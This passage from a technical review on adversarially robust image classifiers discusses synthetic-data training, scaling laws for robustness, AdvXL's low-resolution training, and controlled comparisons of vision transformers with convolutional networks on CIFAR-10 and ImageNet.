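| Weight updates | Gradient descent on all images at once | AdamW or SGD on small batches |

The required vector length is the condition furthest from practice. The length d must grow in proportion to N², which is about 1.6 trillion for ImageNet, as well as to d_h and the inverse square of the target loss. Even the artificial experiments, with d = 1,024, d_h = 128 and up to 22 images, don't clearly meet this condition.

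Benign overfitting also can't explain why Singh's transformers improved with longer training. It requires a robust training loss near zero, but their training used label smoothing, which gives the correct class a target of about 90% and spreads the rest over all the classes. With 1,000 classes, the cross-entropy can't fall below about 1.0 even for a perfect network, and MixUp and CutMix raise that minimum further.

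## What do more data and larger models add?

Rice and colleagues raised peak robustness on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images. Later groups have trained much larger networks with 50 million or more extra images on CIFAR-10 and over a billion on ImageNet.

### Synthetic images for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers generate more with diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues generated such images to train WideResNets. Wu and colleagues, who also ran the Lion experiments, used 50 million of these images to train ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2 (the 2 is the patch size in pixels) with TRADES and ten-step attacks at 8/255. By default, four in every five training images were synthetic. They averaged the weights during training and tested the last checkpoint, without early stopping.

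One study trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different shares of synthetic images to find the best mix. It measured robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack.

| Synthetic share | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

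With 90% synthetic images, clean and robust accuracy were both about 17 points higher than with real images alone. Even a 10% share added nearly 6 points of robust accuracy and 12 points of clean accuracy. Training only on synthetic images worked almost as well as training on the best mix.

Wu and colleagues' table shows only that the share of synthetic images should be high. WideResNets do best with 80% and ViT-B/2 with 90%, which they take as evidence that transformers need more data. But the difference between 80% and 90% is 0.25 points, or 25 test images, in what appear to be single runs.

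Some of the 17-point gain in robust accuracy probably comes from avoiding overfitting. An epoch on CIFAR-10 is conventionally 50,000 images, whatever their source, so the network that used only real images was trained on each one about 1,000 times. The network that used 90% synthetic images was trained on each real image about 100 times and on most synthetic images no more than once. Early stopping might have made the first network more robust and narrowed the gap.

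### Larger networks and longer runs

Wu and colleagues then increased the network size and the training length. The first row shows the WideResNet that Zekai Wang and colleagues trained on the same synthetic images. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
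| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 was 0.6 points more robust than the WideResNet, but this lead could be chance because the margin of error with 10,000 test images is about ±0.9 points. ViT-B/2 does need less computation, with 21.85 billion operations per forward pass compared with 38.81 billion for the WideResNet.

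Training ViT-B/2 three times as long added 1.2 points of robust accuracy, while switching to ViT-L/2 added 0.9. The two changes took about the same computing time, because ViT-L/2 ran at 3.18 training steps per second and ViT-B/2 at 10.34. Training longer is therefore at least as good a use of that time, and it produces a smaller network. The best result combined both changes. At the reported speeds, the first ViT-B/2 run took under three hours on a large TPU system, and the 10,000-epoch ViT-L/2 run took about 43 hours.

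On CIFAR-100, which has the same image size but 100 classes, scale raised clean accuracy much more than robust accuracy. ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy after 6,000 epochs, compared with 75.22% and 42.67% for the earlier WideResNet-70-16 after 2,000.

### A scaling law for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size and training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) derived such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using nearly all of these images only once per network.

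The images came from generators of seven quality levels. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when the statistics match. The best generator had an FID of 1.65 and the worst 35.54.

For a network with N weights and D training images, one of their fitted laws is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

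L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends only on image quality, so neither a larger network nor more images can reduce it. A separate fit gives robust accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496L.

The largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, WideResNet-94-16, has 366 million weights and processed 500 million images during training. With an FID of 1.65, the law's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which sum to 0.695 and give a predicted robust accuracy of 73.7%. The measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The match is a little lucky, because the law predicts accuracy under PGD, which is usually about a percentage point higher than under AutoAttack, and because the training data also included some real images.

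Starting from this network, the law predicts these gains:

| Change | Predicted gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many weights | 1.9 points |
| Ten times as many images | 2.3 points |
| Synthetic images with an FID of 0 | 4.3 points |

Perfect synthetic images (an FID of 0) would help about as much as a hundredfold increase in computation. This figure is less certain than the other two because an FID of 0 lies outside the range of the data.

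The law also helps to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. Bartoldson and colleagues count the equivalent of 27 forward passes for each image in TRADES with a ten-step attack. The attack takes 21 of these, and computing the loss and updating the weights takes the other 6. Ordinary training takes about 3, so adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation. For their WideResNets, the total is about 7,822 × N × D operations. The values of N and D that minimise L for a given total both grow roughly as the square root of that total, so four times the computation should go into a network twice as large and twice as many images.

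By this standard, WideResNet-70-16 was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training budget for WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million weights, and reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. The smaller network was also trained on better synthetic images, so the new balance between model size and data may not account for the whole gain.

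### The predicted ceiling and human accuracy

With an unlimited network and unlimited images, the first two terms of the law vanish. At an FID of 0, the remaining loss is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With images from the best existing generator, the ceiling is about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula that handles low-quality images better, and its limiting loss of 0.52 corresponds to about 87%. The exact ceiling is uncertain, but it is well below 100% under both formulas.

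To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that WideResNet-94-16 got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the group classified the attacked versions and later the originals. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

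Using these answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

The agreement between the human figure of 90.46% and the 90% ceiling may be partly a coincidence. AutoAttack made these images to fool one particular network, and attacking a more robust network would produce different ones. Three raters from a single research group are also a small sample. Still, the study gives good evidence that a budget of 8/255 can change what a 32-pixel picture appears to show, so 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible goal at this budget.

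Even human-level accuracy is far out of reach through scaling alone. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is several hundred million times the compute used for WideResNet-94-16.

### Does the law apply to transformers?

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their laws only to WideResNets and left vision transformers on ImageNet to future work. Wu and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the laws on CIFAR-10. The predictions below come from the formula, with an FID of 1.82 for the synthetic images and 50,000 images per epoch.

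| Network | Epochs | Predicted | Measured under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 70.5% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 69.0% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 70.8% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 70.6% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 73.1% | 74.97% |

All four transformer runs did between 1.5 and 2.3 points better than the law predicts for a WideResNet with the same number of weights. The law's predictions of the gains from longer training are about right. Training ViT-B/2 three times as long added 1.2 points, compared with a predicted 1.8, and training ViT-L/2 five times as long added 2.8, compared with a predicted 2.5. Transformers seem to improve with scale at a similar rate as WideResNets, from a somewhat higher starting point, but four runs are too few to fit a separate law.

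The number of weights is also a poor basis for comparing the two architectures, because a convolutional network and a transformer of the same size can need very different amounts of computation. ViT-L/2 has fewer weights than WideResNet-94-16 but needs roughly 80 billion multiplications per forward pass, compared with about 53 billion for the WideResNet.

This matters for Wu and colleagues' claim that ViT-L/2 beat WideResNet-94-16 by 1.26 points despite less favourable conditions. The transformer did have fewer weights, and it trained on fewer unique images of slightly lower quality. But both networks saw about 500 million images in total, so the transformer used about 1.5 times as much computation.

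### AdvXL: small images first

Many more real images are available for ImageNet training. Besides ImageNet-21k, the web collections LAION-400M and DataComp-1B contain 400 million and 1.3 billion captioned images. The difficulty is the compute needed to generate adversarial versions of them all during training.

In 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, introduced a method called AdvXL that makes this affordable. (They are not the group that ranks classifiers by the edges in an image.) The largest networks went through three stages:

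1. A long first stage on 5.12 billion images of 84 by 84 pixels, against two-step attacks.
2. A short second stage on 38.4 million images at 224 pixels, against three-step attacks.
3. A final stage on 6.4 million images at 336 pixels.

Most of the saving in compute comes from processing fewer tokens. With 14-pixel patches, an 84-pixel image has 6 × 6 = 36 patches and a 224-pixel image has 16 × 16 = 256. A transformer's compute is almost proportional to the number of tokens, so a pass over the small image takes about a seventh as much. The weaker attack cuts the remaining compute by a quarter, because it needs three passes per image instead of four.

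| Stage | Patches per image | Passes per image | Share of total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 pixels | 36 | 3 | 91% |
| 224 pixels | 256 | 4 | 6.5% |
| 336 pixels | 576 | 4 | 2.4% |

By this count, training on all 5.12 billion images at 224 pixels with three-step attacks would take about nine times as much compute as the three stages together. Wang and colleagues report a saving of about twenty times, which matches a comparison with full training at 336 pixels.

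The tests used ViT-B with 16-pixel patches, only ImageNet data, and 20-step PGD at 4/255. Every network had the same second stage at 224 pixels. Costs are relative to a network that used 224-pixel images throughout.

| First stage | Relative cost | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images, 224 pixels | 1.0 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
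| Shrunk to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One large block of patches kept, 75% dropped | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| 75% of patches dropped at random | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the image to 112 pixels cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. Dropping patches at random cut computation by the same amount but lowered robust accuracy by 8 points, probably because a small image still shows the whole object. Random dropping also did badly in the earlier experiments with attention-guided dropping.

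Without the short second stage, the network trained at 112 pixels had only 39.3% robust accuracy, 13 points less than with it. The strength of the attack also matters mainly in this stage. Using one, two or three attack steps in the first stage made almost no difference to the final robust accuracy (52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%), and one step gave the best clean accuracy. In the second stage, increasing the number of steps from one to three raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5%.

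Some architectures are hard to train on small images. At 112 pixels, Swin's last grid is 3 by 3, smaller than its 7-by-7 attention window, and Wang and colleagues could not train Swin effectively without changing its design.

### Captions as labels

Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains the vision transformer to match each image with its caption. It uses a fixed text encoder from an earlier CLIP-type model to turn each caption into a vector. The vision transformer learns to turn each image into a vector that is close to its own caption's vector and far from those of the other captions in the batch.

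If hᵢ is the unit-length vector of image i and tᵢ that of its caption, the loss over a batch of n pairs is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,h_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,h_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\,h_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,h_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right],$$

where τ is a learned temperature. The first part asks which caption belongs to the image, and the second asks which image belongs to the caption. The attack changes the pixels to raise this loss, just as it would raise the cross-entropy in ordinary classification. For a picture of a dog on a beach, it moves the image's vector away from "a dog on a beach" and towards the other captions.

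The attacker cannot change the text, and a fixed text encoder adds little computation to training. The encoder's size hardly affects robustness, as ViT-L reached 62.2%, 62.2% and 62.3% robust accuracy with text encoders of three different sizes.

### Separating data, model size and resolution

The main AdvXL runs are below, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The second stage used 38.4 million images at 224 pixels in every run.

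| Network | Added dataset | First stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million images at 112 pixels | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million at 112 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million at 112 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 256 million at 112 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 789 million at 112 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21k | 789 million at 84 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
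| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion at 112 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion at 84 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The best-controlled test of more data is ViT-L trained with and without ImageNet-21k, because both networks processed the same number of images during training. The more varied dataset added 1.4 points of robust accuracy and 1.0 point of clean accuracy. Extending the first stage to three times as many images added a further 2.2 points of robust accuracy and 1.4 points of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues had found that longer training on ImageNet alone had diminishing returns, so the larger dataset also seems to make long training more useful.

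A larger network needs more data to be worthwhile. On ImageNet alone, ViT-H was only 0.2 points more robust than ViT-L, although it took more than three times as much compute to train. With ImageNet-21k, it was 2.2 points more robust, even though it trained on smaller images. The comparison isn't perfect, because ViT-H was trained with two attack steps in the first stage and ViT-L with one.

The largest gain, from 60.5% to 68.2% for ViT-H, came with DataComp-1B. That run also switched to learning from captions and processed more than six times as many images. No AdvXL run separates the effects of the new data, the captions and the longer training. A useful run would train ViT-H on DataComp-1B for only 789 million images.

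The final training stage at 336 pixels probably also helped. After that stage, ViT-H had 83.9% clean accuracy and 69.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The robust figure is 1.6 points above the earlier PGD result, even though AutoAttack is the stronger test. But Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a subset of 5,000 images, so the choice of images may explain some of the difference.

The largest network, ViT-g/14, has about a billion weights. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the latter 11.4 points higher than the best earlier network, a Swin-L. ViT-H, trained on the same data with the same schedule, matched its clean accuracy and was only 1.2 points lower in robust accuracy, a small gap for 5,000 test images. Most of the improvement over earlier work therefore came from the data and the long schedule, and relatively little from the last increase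 in size.

Training ViT-g/14 took about twelve times as much computation as training Swin-L. The ViT-g/14 total is roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations by Bartoldson and colleagues' counting method, only about twice the total for WideResNet-94-16 on CIFAR-10. Ten-step attacks and hundreds of millions of synthetic images can make training very computationally demanding even on 32-pixel images. Few groups could repeat either run, but the weights of ViT-H and ViT-g/14 are free to download from UCSC-VLAA's code repository, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024).

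### Large datasets without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* whether large datasets alone make networks robust. They compared 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks used no gradients and had no limit on how much they could change an image. The attacks included colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the picture, blur and noise, and artistic versions of familiar objects.

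The measure was the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong after the change. On average it fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data. But the models with more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the success rate A, in percent, followed

$$A=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{weights}).$$

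At a fixed model size, ten times as much data therefore lowered the success rate by only about half a point, while ten times as many weights lowered it by 12.5 points. The choice of images seems to matter more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did no better. The 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, so the formula describes a correlation and can't predict what more data would do for a given model.

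Zimmerli and colleagues did not test gradient-based attacks, so their results are little evidence of robustness to small, deliberately chosen changes. Large-scale pre-training did not protect the networks that Mahmood and colleagues attacked with gradient-based methods, and ImageNet-21k was no better than ImageNet for clean pre-training. ImageNet-21k did improve robustness in AdvXL, where the network trained on attacked versions of the extra images. More data seems to help against these attacks mainly when it is used in adversarial training.

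### Leaderboard standings

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank published networks by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack or a stronger attack, if one is known. They accept only deterministic defences that have useful gradients and run no optimisation at test time, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder. Their list of downloadable networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 contains these entries, in a version of the RobustBench repository from March 2025:

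| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, a change made after training | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 43 | XCiT-L12 | 91.73% | 57.58% |

XCiT-L12, from Debenedetti and colleagues, is the highest-ranked transformer. It is 16 points behind the leader, but it was trained without synthetic images, so its rank reflects the training data at least as much as the architecture. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 isn't on the list, but its 74.97% would have put it first. The full leaderboard includes a few networks that can't be downloaded.

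ViT-g/14 reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, a record when Wang and colleagues published it in 2024. The best earlier networks, Swin-L at 59.6% and a ConvNeXt-L with a ConvStem at 59.4%, had used only ImageNet's own training images.

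## Are robust transformers better than robust convolutional networks?

The highest-ranked robust networks differ in data, size and training time as well as architecture, so we can't tell from a leaderboard which architecture is better. Experiments that train both kinds of network under similar conditions are more useful, and their results have changed as the conditions became more equal.

The first comparisons used networks trained without adversarial examples, and some found large gaps. At a budget of ε = 0.001, Shao and colleagues measured 48.1% robust accuracy for ViT-S and 6.1% for ShuffleNet, a convolutional network designed for phones. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai and colleagues compared two networks of similar size and clean accuracy and found a smaller gap at the same budget, with 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. Both fell to 0.0% at the usual budget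 of 4/255, so any difference that matters there has to come from adversarial training.

### A tie on ImageNet

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially for 100 epochs with a one-step attack at 4/255.

| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
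| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The transformer seems to be nine points ahead of the standard ResNet-50, but replacing ResNet-50's ReLU activation with the transformer's GELU removed the whole gap. The activation probably matters less when the training attack is stronger, because Salman's ReLU ResNet-50, trained with three attack steps, came much closer to the GELU ResNet-50.

The comparison behind this tie was not fully controlled, because the two networks were trained with different recipes. Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with SGD and without heavy augmentation, and DeiT-S with AdamW, RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix. They tried swapping the recipes, but ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with heavy augmentation, and DeiT-S lost more than eight points with ResNet's recipe. Each network was therefore trained with a recipe that worked for it, though not necessarily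 its best one. Debenedetti and colleagues later raised DeiT-S to 37.90% with their light recipe, 2.4 points above the GELU ResNet-50, but they took the ResNet figure from Bai's paper and did not look for a better ResNet recipe.

The choice of test images also matters at this scale. Bai and colleagues tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. When Singh and colleagues retested the same pair on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses, DeiT-S led 36.56% to 35.54%.

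### Opposite results on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette

Mo and colleagues compared ResNets with Swin at 8/255 and got opposite results on their two small datasets. The table also includes their plain transformers, which they trained with the same recipe as Swin. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, and none of these runs used the ARD and PRM warm-up methods.

| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
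|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 million | 49.02% | 61.00% |
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 47.40% | 63.40% |
| Swin-Ti | 27.5 million | 43.98% | 71.80% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 66.9 million | 51.33% | 62.00% |
| Swin-S | 48.8 million | 44.88% | 73.80% |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 49.06% | 67.00% |

Imagenette's ten classes are all in ImageNet, so pre-training on ImageNet could help a model on Imagenette. Mo and colleagues started both the transformers and the convolutional networks from ImageNet weights, so Swin's lead doesn't come from pre-training only the transformers. Nor does it come from having already seen the test images, because they used the first version of Imagenette. The second version reshuffles the images and puts some of ImageNet's training images into the test set.

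Swin-Ti may still have benefited more from its pre-training, because it is the better ImageNet classifier. After adversarial training, its clean accuracy on Imagenette was 94.8%, compared with 92.0% for ResNet-50. That 2.8-point difference directly explains little of the gap in robust accuracy, because Swin-Ti also kept more of its correct answers under attack (76%, compared with 66% for ResNet-50).

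Augmentation also differed, with the transformers using MixUp and CutMix and the convolutional networks using only crops and flips. Among the transformers, MixUp and CutMix seemed to add at most about three points on Imagenette, so they probably don't explain the lead of nearly eleven.

Swin accounts for most of the contrast between the datasets. DeiT-S was only 1.6 points behind ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 points ahead on Imagenette, where 2.4 points is 12 images out of 500. The way Mo and colleagues adapted the networks to 32-pixel images may also have hurt Swin. They replaced ResNet's first layer, which normally halves the resolution, with one that keeps every pixel position. A transformer that cuts the same image into 4-by-4-pixel patches starts from only an 8-by-8 grid.

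On Imagenette, Swin's advantage over ResNet could come from attention, from Swin's newer components or from its better starting weights. It can't come from shrinking the grid in stages, because ResNet does that too. The comparison doesn't include a modern convolutional network such as ConvNeXt, which would have helped to separate the three possible causes.

Mo and colleagues also claim that Swin-B slightly outperformed WideResNet-50-2 on the full ImageNet, with 38.61% against 38.14%, a figure they took from RobustBench. The Swin-B result includes ARD and PRM. Without them it was 37.91%, slightly below the WideResNet. Swin-B also had more weights, but it was adversarially trained for only ten epochs, compared with 100 for the WideResNet. Under these conditions, a half-point difference in either direction doesn't show which architecture is more robust.

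### The EasyRobust ranking

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for transformers in *EasyRobust*. They rank robust ImageNet networks from their own library and elsewhere, and the top five are all transformers.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 75.05% | 47.42% |
| Swin-S | 73.41% | 46.76% |
| ViT-B | 70.64% | 43.04% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 67.65% | 41.72% |
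| ResNet-101 | 69.51% | 41.04% |
| ViT-S | 66.43% | 39.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 34.9% |

These rows are all from their own library, and the training was very unequal. The convolutional networks trained for 90 epochs with SGD and simple augmentation. The transformers trained for 300 epochs with AdamW, label smoothing, weight averaging and drop path, which randomly skips parts of the network during training. (Singh and colleagues list 90 epochs for the transformers, but Debenedetti and colleagues, who asked the library's developers, also give 300.) When Singh and colleagues extended ViT-S training from 50 to 300 epochs, the gain was about as large as the 4.3-point gap between ViT-S and ResNet-50 here.

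One convolutional network in the ranking, EfficientNet-B3, was 2.5 points more robust than ViT-S despite having only about 12 million weights and much shorter training. The ranking has no ConvNeXt, so it compares modern transformers mainly with convolutional designs from before 2020.

Newer work has the same imbalance. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies four robust ImageNet classifiers. Its ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation, while its ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with SGD. The paper notes that the recipes differ. Comparing the average of the two convolutional networks with that of the two transformers would therefore partly measure the length of training.

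### Transformers against ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt is a fairer comparison because it uses the same kinds of components as a transformer, apart from attention. Debenedetti and colleagues used their light recipe to train three ConvNeXt networks on ImageNet from random weights for 110 epochs, with one attack step.

| Network | Weights | Operations per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
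| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 4.50 billion | 71.64% | 44.44% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 million | 4.82 billion | 72.34% | 41.78% |
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 4.61 billion | 66.80% | 37.90% |

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that moving from convolutional networks to transformers greatly improves robustness, but the most robust small network in their experiments was ConvNeXt-T, which is convolutional. Its lead is more convincing because they had chosen the training recipe by testing XCiT, one of the transformers it beat. XCiT also contains convolutions in its stem and in every block. DeiT-S, the only one of the three networks whose blocks rely on ordinary attention, finished 6.5 points behind ConvNeXt-T.

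Singh and colleagues narrowed this gap with a better stem and clean pre-training. The table shows ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy minus ViT-S's, in percentage points, when both have the same kind of stem.

| Training | Both with PatchStem | Both with ConvStem |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, crops only, 50 epochs | +5.3 | +3.2 |
| Clean pre-training, crops only, 50 epochs | +2.5 | −2.1 |
| Clean pre-training, heavy augmentation, 50 epochs | +7.3 | +3.5 |
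| Clean pre-training, heavy augmentation, 300 epochs | +4.6 | +1.4 |

ViT-S was more robust than ConvNeXt-T in only one of the eight comparisons. It led by 2.1 points with clean pre-training, a ConvStem and crops as the only augmentation. Heavy augmentation made ConvNeXt-T more robust but not ViT-S, which put ConvNeXt-T ahead by 3.5 points. A study that tested only one of these two settings could have found either model more robust, depending on the setting.

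ConvNeXt-T's final lead of 1.4 points, 49.5% to 48.1%, is about 70 of the 5,000 test images. It also has 25% more weights than ViT-S with a ConvStem, though it needs 8% fewer operations. At 50 epochs, moving from ViT-S to ViT-M added 4.8 points of robust accuracy for 73% more weights. If the gain is proportional to the logarithm of the size, 25% more weights would add very roughly two points, enough to cancel ConvNeXt-T's lead. But a ViT enlarged to match ConvNeXt-T's weights would need noticeably more computation, so which network is more robust could depend on whether weights or operations are held equal.

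### Larger networks

The best comparisons among larger networks also use AutoAttack at 4/255 on ImageNet. The first two rows come from Singh and colleagues, and every network in them has a ConvStem. Singh and colleagues also tested the networks in the third row, which Liu and colleagues trained. Each cell gives the number of weights in millions, the number of operations in billions and the robust accuracy.

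| Training | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs, two attack steps | ConvNeXt-S: 50.3, 8.8, 52.42% | ViT-M: 39.5, 8.4, 48.80% |
| 250 epochs, two attack steps | ConvNeXt-B: 88.8, 16.0, 56.14% | ViT-B: 87.1, 17.9, 54.66% |
| 300 epochs, three attack steps | ConvNeXt-B: 88.6, 15.4, 55.82% | Swin-B: 87.7, 15.5, 56.16% |

ConvNeXt-B beats ViT-B by 1.5 points in robust accuracy with almost the same number of weights and 11% fewer operations, so size can't explain its lead here. ViT-B is slightly more accurate on clean images (76.3% versus 75.9%).

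ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B are the most closely matched pair in size and computation, and Swin-B leads by only 0.34 points, or 17 test images. The scores of the larger ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were similarly close, although different groups trained them. Swin's large lead over ResNet on Imagenette and in EasyRobust therefore disappears when the comparison is with a convolutional network as recent as Swin.

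Singh and colleagues conclude that neither ViT nor ConvNeXt is clearly better. Their results slightly favour ConvNeXt on ℓ∞ robustness, but they also count robustness to attacks in other norms, where ViT did better.

CIFAR-10 doesn't contradict this, since the small lead of ViT-B/2 over a WideResNet there could be chance.

### Hybrids and state-space networks

If convolution and attention are about equally good, combining them might be better than using either alone. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests this on six small datasets, including photographs of aircraft, flowers and pets and satellite images of land use. It fine-tunes 40 pre-trained networks using ten-step attacks with perturbations of up to 4/255, groups the networks by size and tunes each network's settings separately.

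After 50 epochs, a convolutional network was best on every dataset. ConvNeXt-B came first overall. CoAtNet-2, a hybrid with convolutions in its early stages and attention in its later ones, took second and third place from two different sets of starting weights. The ranking combines clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack in three norms, and accuracy on images with computer-generated corruptions such as noise, blur and snow. ConvNeXt-B averaged about 66% across these five measures and the six datasets, and CoAtNet-2 about 63%.

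Hybrids did better among networks with 5 to 10 million weights. CoaT-Tiny was the best, ranking 18th out of 80 combinations of network and loss, ahead of many much larger networks. The paper reports a significant advantage for small hybrids over small convolutional networks, but its categories are unclear, since it lists the runner-up, EdgeNeXt, as convolutional in one place and discusses it as a hybrid in another.

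The choice of loss may also affect the ranking. In this study, convolutional and hybrid networks gained clearly from TRADES, while attention-based ones did about equally well with TRADES and plain adversarial training. The ImageNet comparisons above used plain adversarial training, so they may understate how well convolutional networks can perform. However, ConvNeXt-B's advantage is less certain than the ranking suggests, because its starting weights came from a larger dataset than those of many competitors. Each network also had a fixed amount of compute for tuning, so networks that train slowly got fewer attempts.

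State-space networks replace attention with a running summary of the patches seen so far. At each patch x_t, the network updates a hidden state h and computes an output y:

$$h_t=\bar A\,h_{t-1}+\bar B\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t.$$

VMamba is a vision network of this kind. Its matrices depend on the input, and it processes the patches in four directions so that information can travel both ways. Its computation grows linearly with the number of patches.

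In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) adversarially fine-tuned state-space networks from ImageNet weights. These networks had the best clean and robust accuracy on Imagenette, but ViT did better on CIFAR-10. Mo and colleagues found the same pattern with Swin. VMamba, a state-space network, processes the image in stages like Swin, so both results may have more to do with how well a staged design fits a 32-pixel image than with attention.

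### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A fair comparison needs models with the same number of weights and the same computation per image, trained from equivalent starting weights with the same augmentation, epochs, attack steps and image resolution. Resolution alone can change robust accuracy by about a percentage point. The table shows how well the main comparisons meet the conditions that vary most. Both models in every pair appear to use the same number of attack steps and the same resolution.

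| Study and networks | Size and computation | Starting weights | Optimiser and augmentation | Epochs | Leader in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues: GELU ResNet-50, DeiT-S | Close | Both random | Different | Same | Tie |
| Mo and colleagues: ResNet-50, Swin-Ti | Weights fairly close | Both ImageNet | Different augmentation | Same | ResNet by 5.0 (CIFAR-10), Swin by 10.8 (Imagenette) |
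| Mao and colleagues: ResNet-50, ViT-S | Close | Not specified | Different | 90 and 300 | ViT by 4.3 |
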